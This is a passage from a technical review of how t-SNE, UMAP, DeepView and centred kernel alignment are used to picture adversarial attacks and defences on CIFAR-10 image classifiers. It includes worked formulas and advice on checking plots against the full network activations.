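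Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 test images and a ResNet-20 with 91.7% accuracy. A vote among an image's five nearest neighbours on the map matched the network's prediction for 96.3% of the images, compared with 18.3% on a UMAP map based on pixel distances. A large improvement is expected because DeepView's distance already includes the network's predictions. The map's background had the right class for 99.5% of the images used to fit the inverse map but only 83.3% of held-out images, so it is less reliable in the spaces between points.

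They also added one adversarial example, a ship that the fast gradient sign method had turned into a car. It landed in a small car region surrounded by ships. The artificial images from positions around it looked much alike and resembled ships, but the network's classification switched from ship to car and back. Schulz and colleagues relate this pattern, which an accuracy figure does not show, to "pockets", small areas of one class inside another.

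The plot's background shows only a curved two-dimensional sheet through the 3,072-dimensional space of images, and an attack can leave that sheet in any of the other directions. A point deep inside a large region classified as ship may therefore have an adversarial example very close to it that does not appear on the plot.

### A robust first layer

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, used DeepView to support a defence that changes only the first layer of a network. In a ResNet-20, they enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 pixels to 15 by 15, raised their number from 16 to 256, and added a step that keeps the largest value in each 5 by 5 window. They expected this to filter out much of the attack before it reached later layers. The main CIFAR-10 results use a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one:

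| ResNet-20 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer | 91.26% | 42.86% | 27.03% | 12.41% |
| New first layer | 83.09% | 59.56% | 59.98% | 55.14% |

The improvement under AutoAttack is large, although clean accuracy falls by eight points. The PGD result is suspicious, because 40 steps of PGD should be at least as strong an attack as a single FGSM step with the same budget. PGD was slightly weaker than FGSM in all three CIFAR-10 network designs with the new layer, but always stronger with the ordinary layer. PGD was probably not well tuned to the modified networks, so AutoAttack is the more reliable test.

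Suresh and colleagues made one DeepView map for each network, using the same 300 test images under an attack that the main text does not name. Each point has the colour of its true class, and a ring marks points where the network's prediction differs from the background colour. The network with the ordinary first layer misclassified most of the images and its regions looked scattered, while the network with the new layer misclassified far fewer. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the new network has better margins around its decision regions.

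The plot adds little to the accuracies in the table. If the attack was PGD, those accuracies already imply that about 219 of the 300 plotted points would be misclassified by the ordinary network and 120 by the modified one. An error rate estimated from 300 points is also less precise, with a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, compared with about half a point for the full test set.

The maps do not support the claim about margins well, though it would be new information. Each network has its own distances and map, so the widths of the regions are not on a common scale. UMAP also adjusts to local density, which changes how much room each group gets. Suresh and colleagues take the small number of rings as a sign that the maps are accurate, but the rings show how accurate the background is only at the images. Margins concern the space between images, where Schulz and colleagues found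 the background less accurate.

The study's tests of each change are more informative than a comparison of the two maps, which could not have separated the effects. With PGD at 1/255, larger filters alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy from about 27% to 45.5%, the added 5 by 5 step alone raised it to 45.4%, and more filters alone raised it only to 29.9%. Together, the three changes raised it to 59.9%.

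Suresh and colleagues also measured how much the attack changes the features after the first block of layers. Their score is higher when the changes are small, and it rose from 22.66 to 89.92 with the new layer. This measurement is more direct than looking at a map, but the score divides the change in the features by the peak value of the input image, so a layer that made all its outputs smaller would score better without protecting the network. Dividing by the size of the clean features would avoid this problem.

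The main limitation is still the perturbation budget. Suresh and colleagues compare their network with one trained adversarially at 8/255, which scored 36.47% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Training the second network to resist changes eight times as large reduced its clean accuracy, so its lower score at 1/255 does not show which defence is stronger at 8/255. The supplement includes larger budgets, but the RobustBench leaderboard for 8/255 has no entry for the new layer.

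### How researchers choose their maps

Papers on other topics also use t-SNE and UMAP for claims these methods do not support well. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the study of interactive visual tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31. They found no stated reason for the choice of method in 44% of the papers.

One task in Jeon and colleagues' classification, "class separability investigation", closely matches the use of plots in defence papers. The analyst colours points by class and judges how distinctly the classes separate, often to explain a trained classifier. Jeon and colleagues consider PCA and a related method, multidimensional scaling, better suited to this task than t-SNE and UMAP, although those two can show how much classes mix.

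These counts do not show how often papers on adversarial robustness make the same mistake. Jeon and colleagues searched visualisation journals and conferences for papers that proposed visual analytics methods or systems, so a typical defence paper from a machine learning conference would not have qualified. They also judged misuse by whether each method suited its task, so a paper could count as misuse even if its conclusion was correct. About half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling also involved some misuse.

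Interviews with 12 researchers who use these methods help explain the problem. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups. Four did so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP partly because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. One participant said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification".

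Tuning a map for clear separation is especially risky in a defence paper. A researcher might try several perplexities for the defended network and keep the map with the cleanest clusters, but use the default perplexity for the ordinary network. The difference between the two plots would then partly reflect the unequal tuning. Jeon and colleagues found that almost none of the studies they examined reported such settings, so readers would have had little chance of noticing the mismatch.

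Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on these methods, all of whom agreed that misuse persists. Their agreement is weak evidence of how widespread misuse is, because they were recruited for having written papers on the problem. Their explanations are still useful. Five blamed the convenience of well-maintained t-SNE and UMAP software, and two suggested that people naturally prefer plots with well-separated clusters. Published warnings seem to have had limited effect, since the pattern of misuse was similar in papers that appeared after two influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP.

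### Plots as illustrations

A plot can still illustrate a defence well, whether or not the network is robust. The purpose of Mustafa and colleagues' loss is quicker to grasp from their opening figure than from the formula, and a plot of many clean images could show whether training produced the intended clusters.

Plots can also help researchers find problems that test accuracy doesn't reveal. Schulz and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST after adding a small pattern to some training images of one class and labelling them as another. The network learned to treat the pattern as a sign of the wrong class, but its accuracy on clean test images was still 90%. On a DeepView map of 600 test images, 20 of which carried the pattern, some points labelled as trousers lay unexpectedly close to the bags. The artificial images from that area showed bags with a pattern in the top right corner.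 Schulz and colleagues knew what to look for, but someone who didn't could have followed the same clue.

The caption of a plot of attacked images should name the attack and its budget, explain how the images were chosen, and state whether both networks were mapped with the same settings. It should also give the share of all attacked images that the network still classifies correctly. If Mustafa and colleagues' figure had included that number for PGD, readers would have known that the ship was among the minority of test images the network still classified correctly.

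## Checking a plot against the full activations

The attack success rate in the caption shows how often an attack fooled the network, but not whether the plot places the attacked images correctly. The researcher can check their placement using the full activations behind the plot. Distances, angles and nearest neighbours are easy to compute in 512 dimensions, and several studies have measured attacked CIFAR-10 images this way.

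### Where attacked images land

Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG11 for long enough to come close to neural collapse, in which each class gathers at its mean and the means are equally spaced. They then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and measured how much of this arrangement survived in the penultimate layer. Their measure of within-class spread is

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_W)$$

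where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the images around their own class means and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because the class means span only nine of the 512 dimensions. With a single activation, the formula would give the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. If those variances were 1 and 4, the spread would be 0.25. At complete neural collapse it is 0.

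For the angles, they compute the cosine between each pair of centred class means and average the distances of these cosines from the ideal value of $-1/9$. This measure is also 0 at complete collapse. Their nearest-class-mean accuracy is the share of images that lie closer to the clean mean of their true class than to any other clean class mean.

On clean images, the spread and the angle measure both fell towards zero during training. Adding Gaussian noise to the images weakened the arrangement only slightly. PGD destroyed it when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true class, though smaller attacks, at 2/255 and 4/255, did less damage.

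Grouping by true class can hide a pattern. Suppose an attack on an idealised network moves the airplanes in equal numbers to the other nine class means. The ten centred means add up to zero, so the average of those nine is $-m/9$, where $m$ is the airplane mean. The average of the attacked airplanes is therefore close to the centre, although none of them lies there.

Su and colleagues therefore regrouped the images by predicted class. The average of each group now pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class, with a generally small angle between them. For scale, Su and colleagues contrast 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, with the 96 degrees between two clean class means. An untargeted attack only pushes an image away from its true class, so it could have left the images pointing at no class in particular.

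The predicted classes had unequal numbers of images, which complicates the comparison. Su and colleagues therefore ran a targeted attack that made the network assign every image to the class after its own in a fixed cycle. The class means of the attacked images were again almost equally spaced in angle and closely matched the directions of their target classes, but their lengths varied and the images scattered more widely around them.

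Su and colleagues say the attacked images land almost exactly at the target class mean. The measurements support this for the direction of each group's average, but less so for individual images or for distance. In the idealised network, an image in the target's direction but half as far from the centre as the target mean is 0.5 from that mean and 1.17 from every other. An image in the same direction but twice as far from the centre as the target mean is 1 from that mean and 2.33 from the others. The target class is the nearest to both images, and a neighbour embedding could easily put them in the same cluster.

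These results agree with Steinberg and Munro's near-perfect POP-2 scores for BIM, although Steinberg and Munro used test images and a smaller budget.

### Clean and attacked images in robust networks

The result was different when Su and colleagues adversarially trained the same two designs until they classified every attacked training image correctly. The clean and attacked class means formed matching arrangements, and the angle between corresponding means shrank towards zero, although the attacked images still scattered more than the clean ones. An accurate map of these images should therefore show each attacked point in its own class's cluster.

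The match did not hold for test images, where robust accuracy was below 40% and the attacked images no longer formed the regular arrangement. A map of training images would therefore make the defence look far better than a map of test images, even if both were accurate. The caption needs to state which set the images came from.

A network can be robust without forming tight clusters. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions. Both parts of its training loss fell to near zero, but the spread of the clusters stayed roughly ten times larger than with ordinary adversarial training, and the class means did not approach equal spacing. Loose clusters in a plot of a TRADES network are no reason to think its defence has failed.

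Su and colleagues also found that in the early layers of the ordinarily trained networks, the attacked images clustered about as tightly as the clean ones. Assigning each attacked image to the nearest class mean in those layers gave the true class about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 0% for the full network. The results were the same for training and test images.

This supports the t-SNE maps by Valentim and colleagues, in which most attacked images stayed close to their clean versions until late in the network. It does not show that the early layers would work as a defence, because the attack did not target them. The same limit applies to the middle-layer vote by Sun and colleagues.

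### Centred kernel alignment

To compare clean and attacked activations across many layers, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which summarises the similarity of two sets of activations in one number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ be the table of clean activations and $Y$ the table of attacked ones, with the images in the same order and each column centred on zero. The linear version is

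$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number comes from a calculation that is easier to picture. Take the dot product of every pair of images in $X$, which gives a large table, and do the same for $Y$. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables when each is treated as one long vector. It is 1 if the tables match up to scale, and near 0 if pairs that are similar in $X$ are no more likely than others to be similar in $Y$.

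Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, computed CKA between clean and attacked activations at every layer of a WRN-28-10, the same wide residual design that Valentim and colleagues studied. They used an attack of 20 PGD steps at 8/255. In the ordinarily trained network, CKA was high in the first layers and close to zero at the last. In an adversarially trained one, it stayed high until about the last ten layers. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, found the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training in CIFAR-10 networks that learn partly or wholly without class labels.

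CKA and the t-SNE overlap measure therefore agree at the two ends of an undefended network, but they may disagree in the middle. In further tests with narrower versions of the network, Cianfarani and colleagues found that clean and attacked activations differed at all but the first few layers, whereas the overlap on the t-SNE maps stayed close to 1 through many more layers. Both results can be right, because t-SNE keeps an attacked image beside its clean version as long as the two remain nearest neighbours.

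An attack can succeed even when CKA in a layer is high. The robust WRN-28-10 had 87.6% clean accuracy and 44.2% robust accuracy on test images, so the attack succeeded on about half the images that the network had classified correctly. A layer with high CKA can also be important for robustness. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the reverse experiment, in which retraining only the first two modules of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the ordinary way removed their robustness, with little effect on clean accuracy. A difference too small to lower CKA in an early layer may still grow in later layers and cause a wrong answer.

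### What CKA can miss

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotations because two separately trained networks need not store the same information in the same units. This is a serious limitation when comparing clean and attacked images in one network, because CKA misses any change that only rotates the activations.

Suppose neural collapse is complete and a targeted attack moves every airplane to the automobile mean, every automobile to the bird mean, and so on around the cycle. Two airplanes still have a dot product of 1, and an airplane and an automobile still have a dot product of $-1/9$. The table of dot products has not changed, so CKA is exactly 1, though the network now misclassifies every image.

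If the attack instead scatters each class evenly over the other nine means, $Y^\top X$ becomes $-1/9$ of $X^\top X$, and CKA is $(1/9)^2$, or about 0.01. Each image has moved as far as in the cyclic attack, and the success rate is again 100%. The near-zero CKA in the last layer of Cianfarani and colleagues' undefended network is therefore evidence that the attack scattered the classes as well as moving them.

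Extreme points can also distort CKA. If one image lies 100 times as far from the centre as the rest, its dot product with itself is 10,000 times as large as theirs, and the calculation then squares that number. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, tested this on 10,000 sets of activations from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They moved 2% of the points in random directions, and CKA fell almost to zero as those points went farther out. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a case in which moving a single point was enough, although the classes remained just as separable. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, also showed that one can change CKA greatly with little change in what a network does.

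CKA can also be too high when there are few images and each has many activations. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard version then tends towards 1 even for unrelated random data. For two independent tables of Gaussian noise with $n$ images and $p$ activations per image, CKA is about $p/(n+p)$. With 1,000 images, this is 0.34 for the 512 activations of a ResNet-18's penultimate layer and 0.98 for the 65,536 of its first layer. Real activations are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it is largest in the early layers, where clean and attacked images seem most alike. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this, and Cianfarani and colleagues used an estimator meant to avoid the problem.

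CKA is a poor measure of detail within a class. Soares and colleagues give an example with two clusters, shuffling the points inside one. CKA between the original and shuffled data approaches 1 as the clusters move apart, even though the shuffled points have new neighbours. A single direction can also dominate the result. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), removing the first principal component greatly weakened a pattern of high CKA between layers.

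Soares and colleagues propose a score that is less sensitive to extreme points. It takes three images at a time, checks whether the first is closer to the second or the third, and measures how often the answer is the same in both sets of activations. Unrelated sets score about 0.5 whatever their size, and moving 2% of the points can change the score by at most about 0.06. But it ignores rotations too, so the cyclic attack would still score a perfect 1.

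For a single network, a simpler option is to subtract each image's clean activations from its attacked ones and measure how far the image moved and towards which class. This works because both sets of activations come from the same units.

### Distance to each class

Pócoš and colleagues did something similar with four attacks, each of which keeps a different kind of change small. PGD moved images in among the wrong class, but Carlini-Wagner (CW) often did not. An attack that minimises the sum of all pixel changes behaved much like CW. With an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, the altered images had slightly more neighbours from the wrong class than from the right one.

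They also estimated how far an attacked image lies from a class as a whole. A distance to the nearest single image can be misleading, because an attacked image might lie in the middle of several trucks without being especially close to any of them. They therefore take the $k$ nearest images of a class, $h_1, \ldots, h_k$, and find the blend of them that comes closest to the attacked activations $h$:

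$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i h_i - h\Big\|, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If $h$ lies halfway between two trucks, the best blend is half of each and the distance is 0.

Distances from different layers are not on a common scale, so Pócoš and colleagues also compared the layers using the original pictures. At each layer, they found the best blend of training images from all classes, applied the same weights to the original pictures, and measured how far the result was from the true and predicted classes. PGD again had the largest effect. On CIFAR-10, most of the shift towards the predicted class came in the last few hidden layers, where attacked and clean points also separated on the t-SNE maps.

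The drawback of the extra step is that it measures the final distance between pictures, and pixel distances are a poor guide to class. A plot of one layer doesn't need the step, because the researcher can compute the distance to each class directly in that layer and divide it by the distance between the two class means.

Pócoš and colleagues also compared their UMAP maps with the full activations, using a score that is high when two groups share many close neighbours. On the maps, attacked images mixed with the test images at most layers, and PGD images stood out most towards the final layers. The score confirmed the mixing on handwritten digits, with PGD images separating earlier than the others. They did not check the CIFAR-10 maps this way because the calculation could be unstable.

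### False and missing neighbours

None of these measurements directly tests the map. CKA between the map and the activations would be a poor test, because t-SNE and UMAP stretch distances by design. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that a stretch can change CKA even when it preserves the order of all distances, and therefore each point's nearest neighbours.

Two widely used scores look at neighbours instead. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in the activations. Continuity penalises missing neighbours, which are close in the activations but not on the map. For $n$ points and $k$ neighbours, they are

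$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in U_i}\big(r(i,j)-k\big)$$

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in V_i}\big(\hat r(i,j)-k\big)$$

Here $U_i$ contains the false neighbours of point $i$, and $V_i$ contains its missing neighbours. The rank $r(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the nearest point to $i$ in the activations, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. $\hat r(i,j)$ is the same rank on the map. The fraction in front scales the total so that the worst possible map scores 0.

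When there are many points, these scores can stay high even for badly placed images. On a map of 9,276 clean and 500 attacked images, with $k = 10$, the largest possible penalty for one point is 97,605. If four of an image's ten neighbours on the map are false, with true ranks of 60, 110, 510 and 1,010, the penalties are 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. These add up to 1,650, so the image still scores 0.983. If the map puts an image in the wrong cluster and all ten neighbours have true ranks of about 1,500, the image scores about 0.85.

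The attacked images also make up only 5.1% of the points. If the clean ones average 0.98 and the attacked ones 0.85, trustworthiness for the whole map is 0.973, which would look excellent to a reader even though a typical attacked image might be in the wrong cluster. The researcher should therefore compute both scores for the attacked images alone. Counting only clean images as neighbours also makes sense, because attacked images then cannot raise one another's scores. With $m$ attacked and $N$ clean images, the fraction becomes $2/\big(mk(2N-3k+1)\big)$, and the outer sum runs over the attacked images.

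Continuity is especially useful for images near a border. Suppose five of an attacked image's ten nearest neighbours are airplanes and five are ships, but the map puts the image among the airplanes. The five false neighbours are probably airplanes that were only slightly too far away to be among the original ten, so trustworthiness hardly changes. But roughly 900 airplanes are now closer to the image on the map than the five missing ships are, so the image's continuity falls to about 0.95, which is a large drop for such a lenient score.

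Both scores depend on $k$. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether $k$ should match the map's perplexity or neighbour count, so it is safest to report the scores for several values of $k$. The paper proposes a different check, called precision, which is computed before the map is made. A point's precision is the total weight of its links to points with the same label, divided by the total weight of all its links.

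For an attacked image, one could use the predicted class as the label and count only links to clean images. If an airplane classified as a ship has 90% of its link weight on ships but appears among the airplanes, the layout step caused the error. If only 20% of the weight is on ships, the links pull the image only weakly toward them, and a different seed is unlikely to help.

### Checking one plot

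Suppose a researcher has a joint t-SNE map of 9,276 clean images and CW versions of 500 of them, and most of the attacked points lie in or beside their original clusters. Readers could mistake this for a failed attack, so the success rate belongs next to the plot. If it is 100%, they will know the attack worked and can ask why the points stayed where they were.

The next step is to find each attacked image's nearest clean image in all 512 dimensions, and to compare its class with the class of the nearest clean point on the map. POP-2 uses only the map. An average for each version is not enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the researcher should count the images in each combination. The results might look like this (the counts are invented):

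| Nearest clean image in the activations | Map: predicted class | Map: another class |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 90 | 60 |
| Another class | 20 | 330 |

POP-2 is 110 out of 500, or 0.22, and the score in the full activations is 150 out of 500, or 0.30, so most of the low score does not come from the projection. But the map misses 60 images that moved next to their predicted class and wrongly shows 20 others as having done so. The researcher should repeat the count without each image's own clean version. If the score in the activations then rises sharply, many attacked images had stayed close to where they started.

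To find out how far the images moved, let $h$ and $h'$ be the clean and attacked activations, and $\mu_y$ and $\mu_{\hat y}$ the clean means of the true and predicted classes. Two ratios are useful:

$$r = \frac{\|h'-h\|}{\|\mu_{\hat y}-\mu_y\|}, \qquad a = \frac{(h'-h)\cdot(\mu_{\hat y}-\mu_y)}{\|\mu_{\hat y}-\mu_y\|^2}$$

The first is the total distance moved, and the second is the progress towards the predicted class. Both are fractions of the distance between the class means. In an idealised network, an image that starts at its class mean crosses the border at $a = 0.5$ and reaches the other mean at $a = 1$.

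An airplane with $r = 0.6$ and $a = 0.55$ has barely crossed the border. Another with $r = 1.6$ and $a = 1$ has moved the full distance toward the ships, but it has also moved sideways by $\sqrt{1.6^2 - 1^2} \approx 1.25$. Both might appear in the middle of the ships on the map. The ratios keep a reader from mistaking the width of a white gap for the strength of an attack. A large sideways move also warns that the image may be unlike any real ship. Comparing the image's distance from the nearest clean ship with the usual distance between clean ships would show whether it is.

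The researcher should then remake the map with several seeds and perplexities, such as ten seeds at each perplexity of 15, 30 and 100, and record which class each attacked image lands beside. An image that lands beside the ships in 29 of 30 maps has a stable position, while one that does so in only 16 probably lies near a border, so its place on any single map means little. Higher perplexities also expose false clumps. If every run starts from the same PCA plot, different seeds may change almost nothing, so it helps to leave out a different tenth of the clean images each time. Perturbation scores can narrow the search to the least stable images.

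To compare CW with FGSM or BIM, the researcher should place the images from every attack on one fixed map of the clean images. Otherwise, readers could mistake a change in the layout of the clean images for a difference between the attacks. The researcher should also check these placements against the activations in the same way.

Lines from each clean point to its attacked version show where the attacked images came from. Without them, a black point among the ships could be an airplane that the attack turned into a ship, or a ship on which the attack failed. Five hundred lines would be hard to read, so it is better to draw about 50, chosen at random rather than for clarity. The length of a line on a t-SNE map is not a reliable distance, but the researcher can colour each line by $r$. A long line in the colour for a small move then marks an image whose point crossed a gap on the map although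 its activations changed only slightly.
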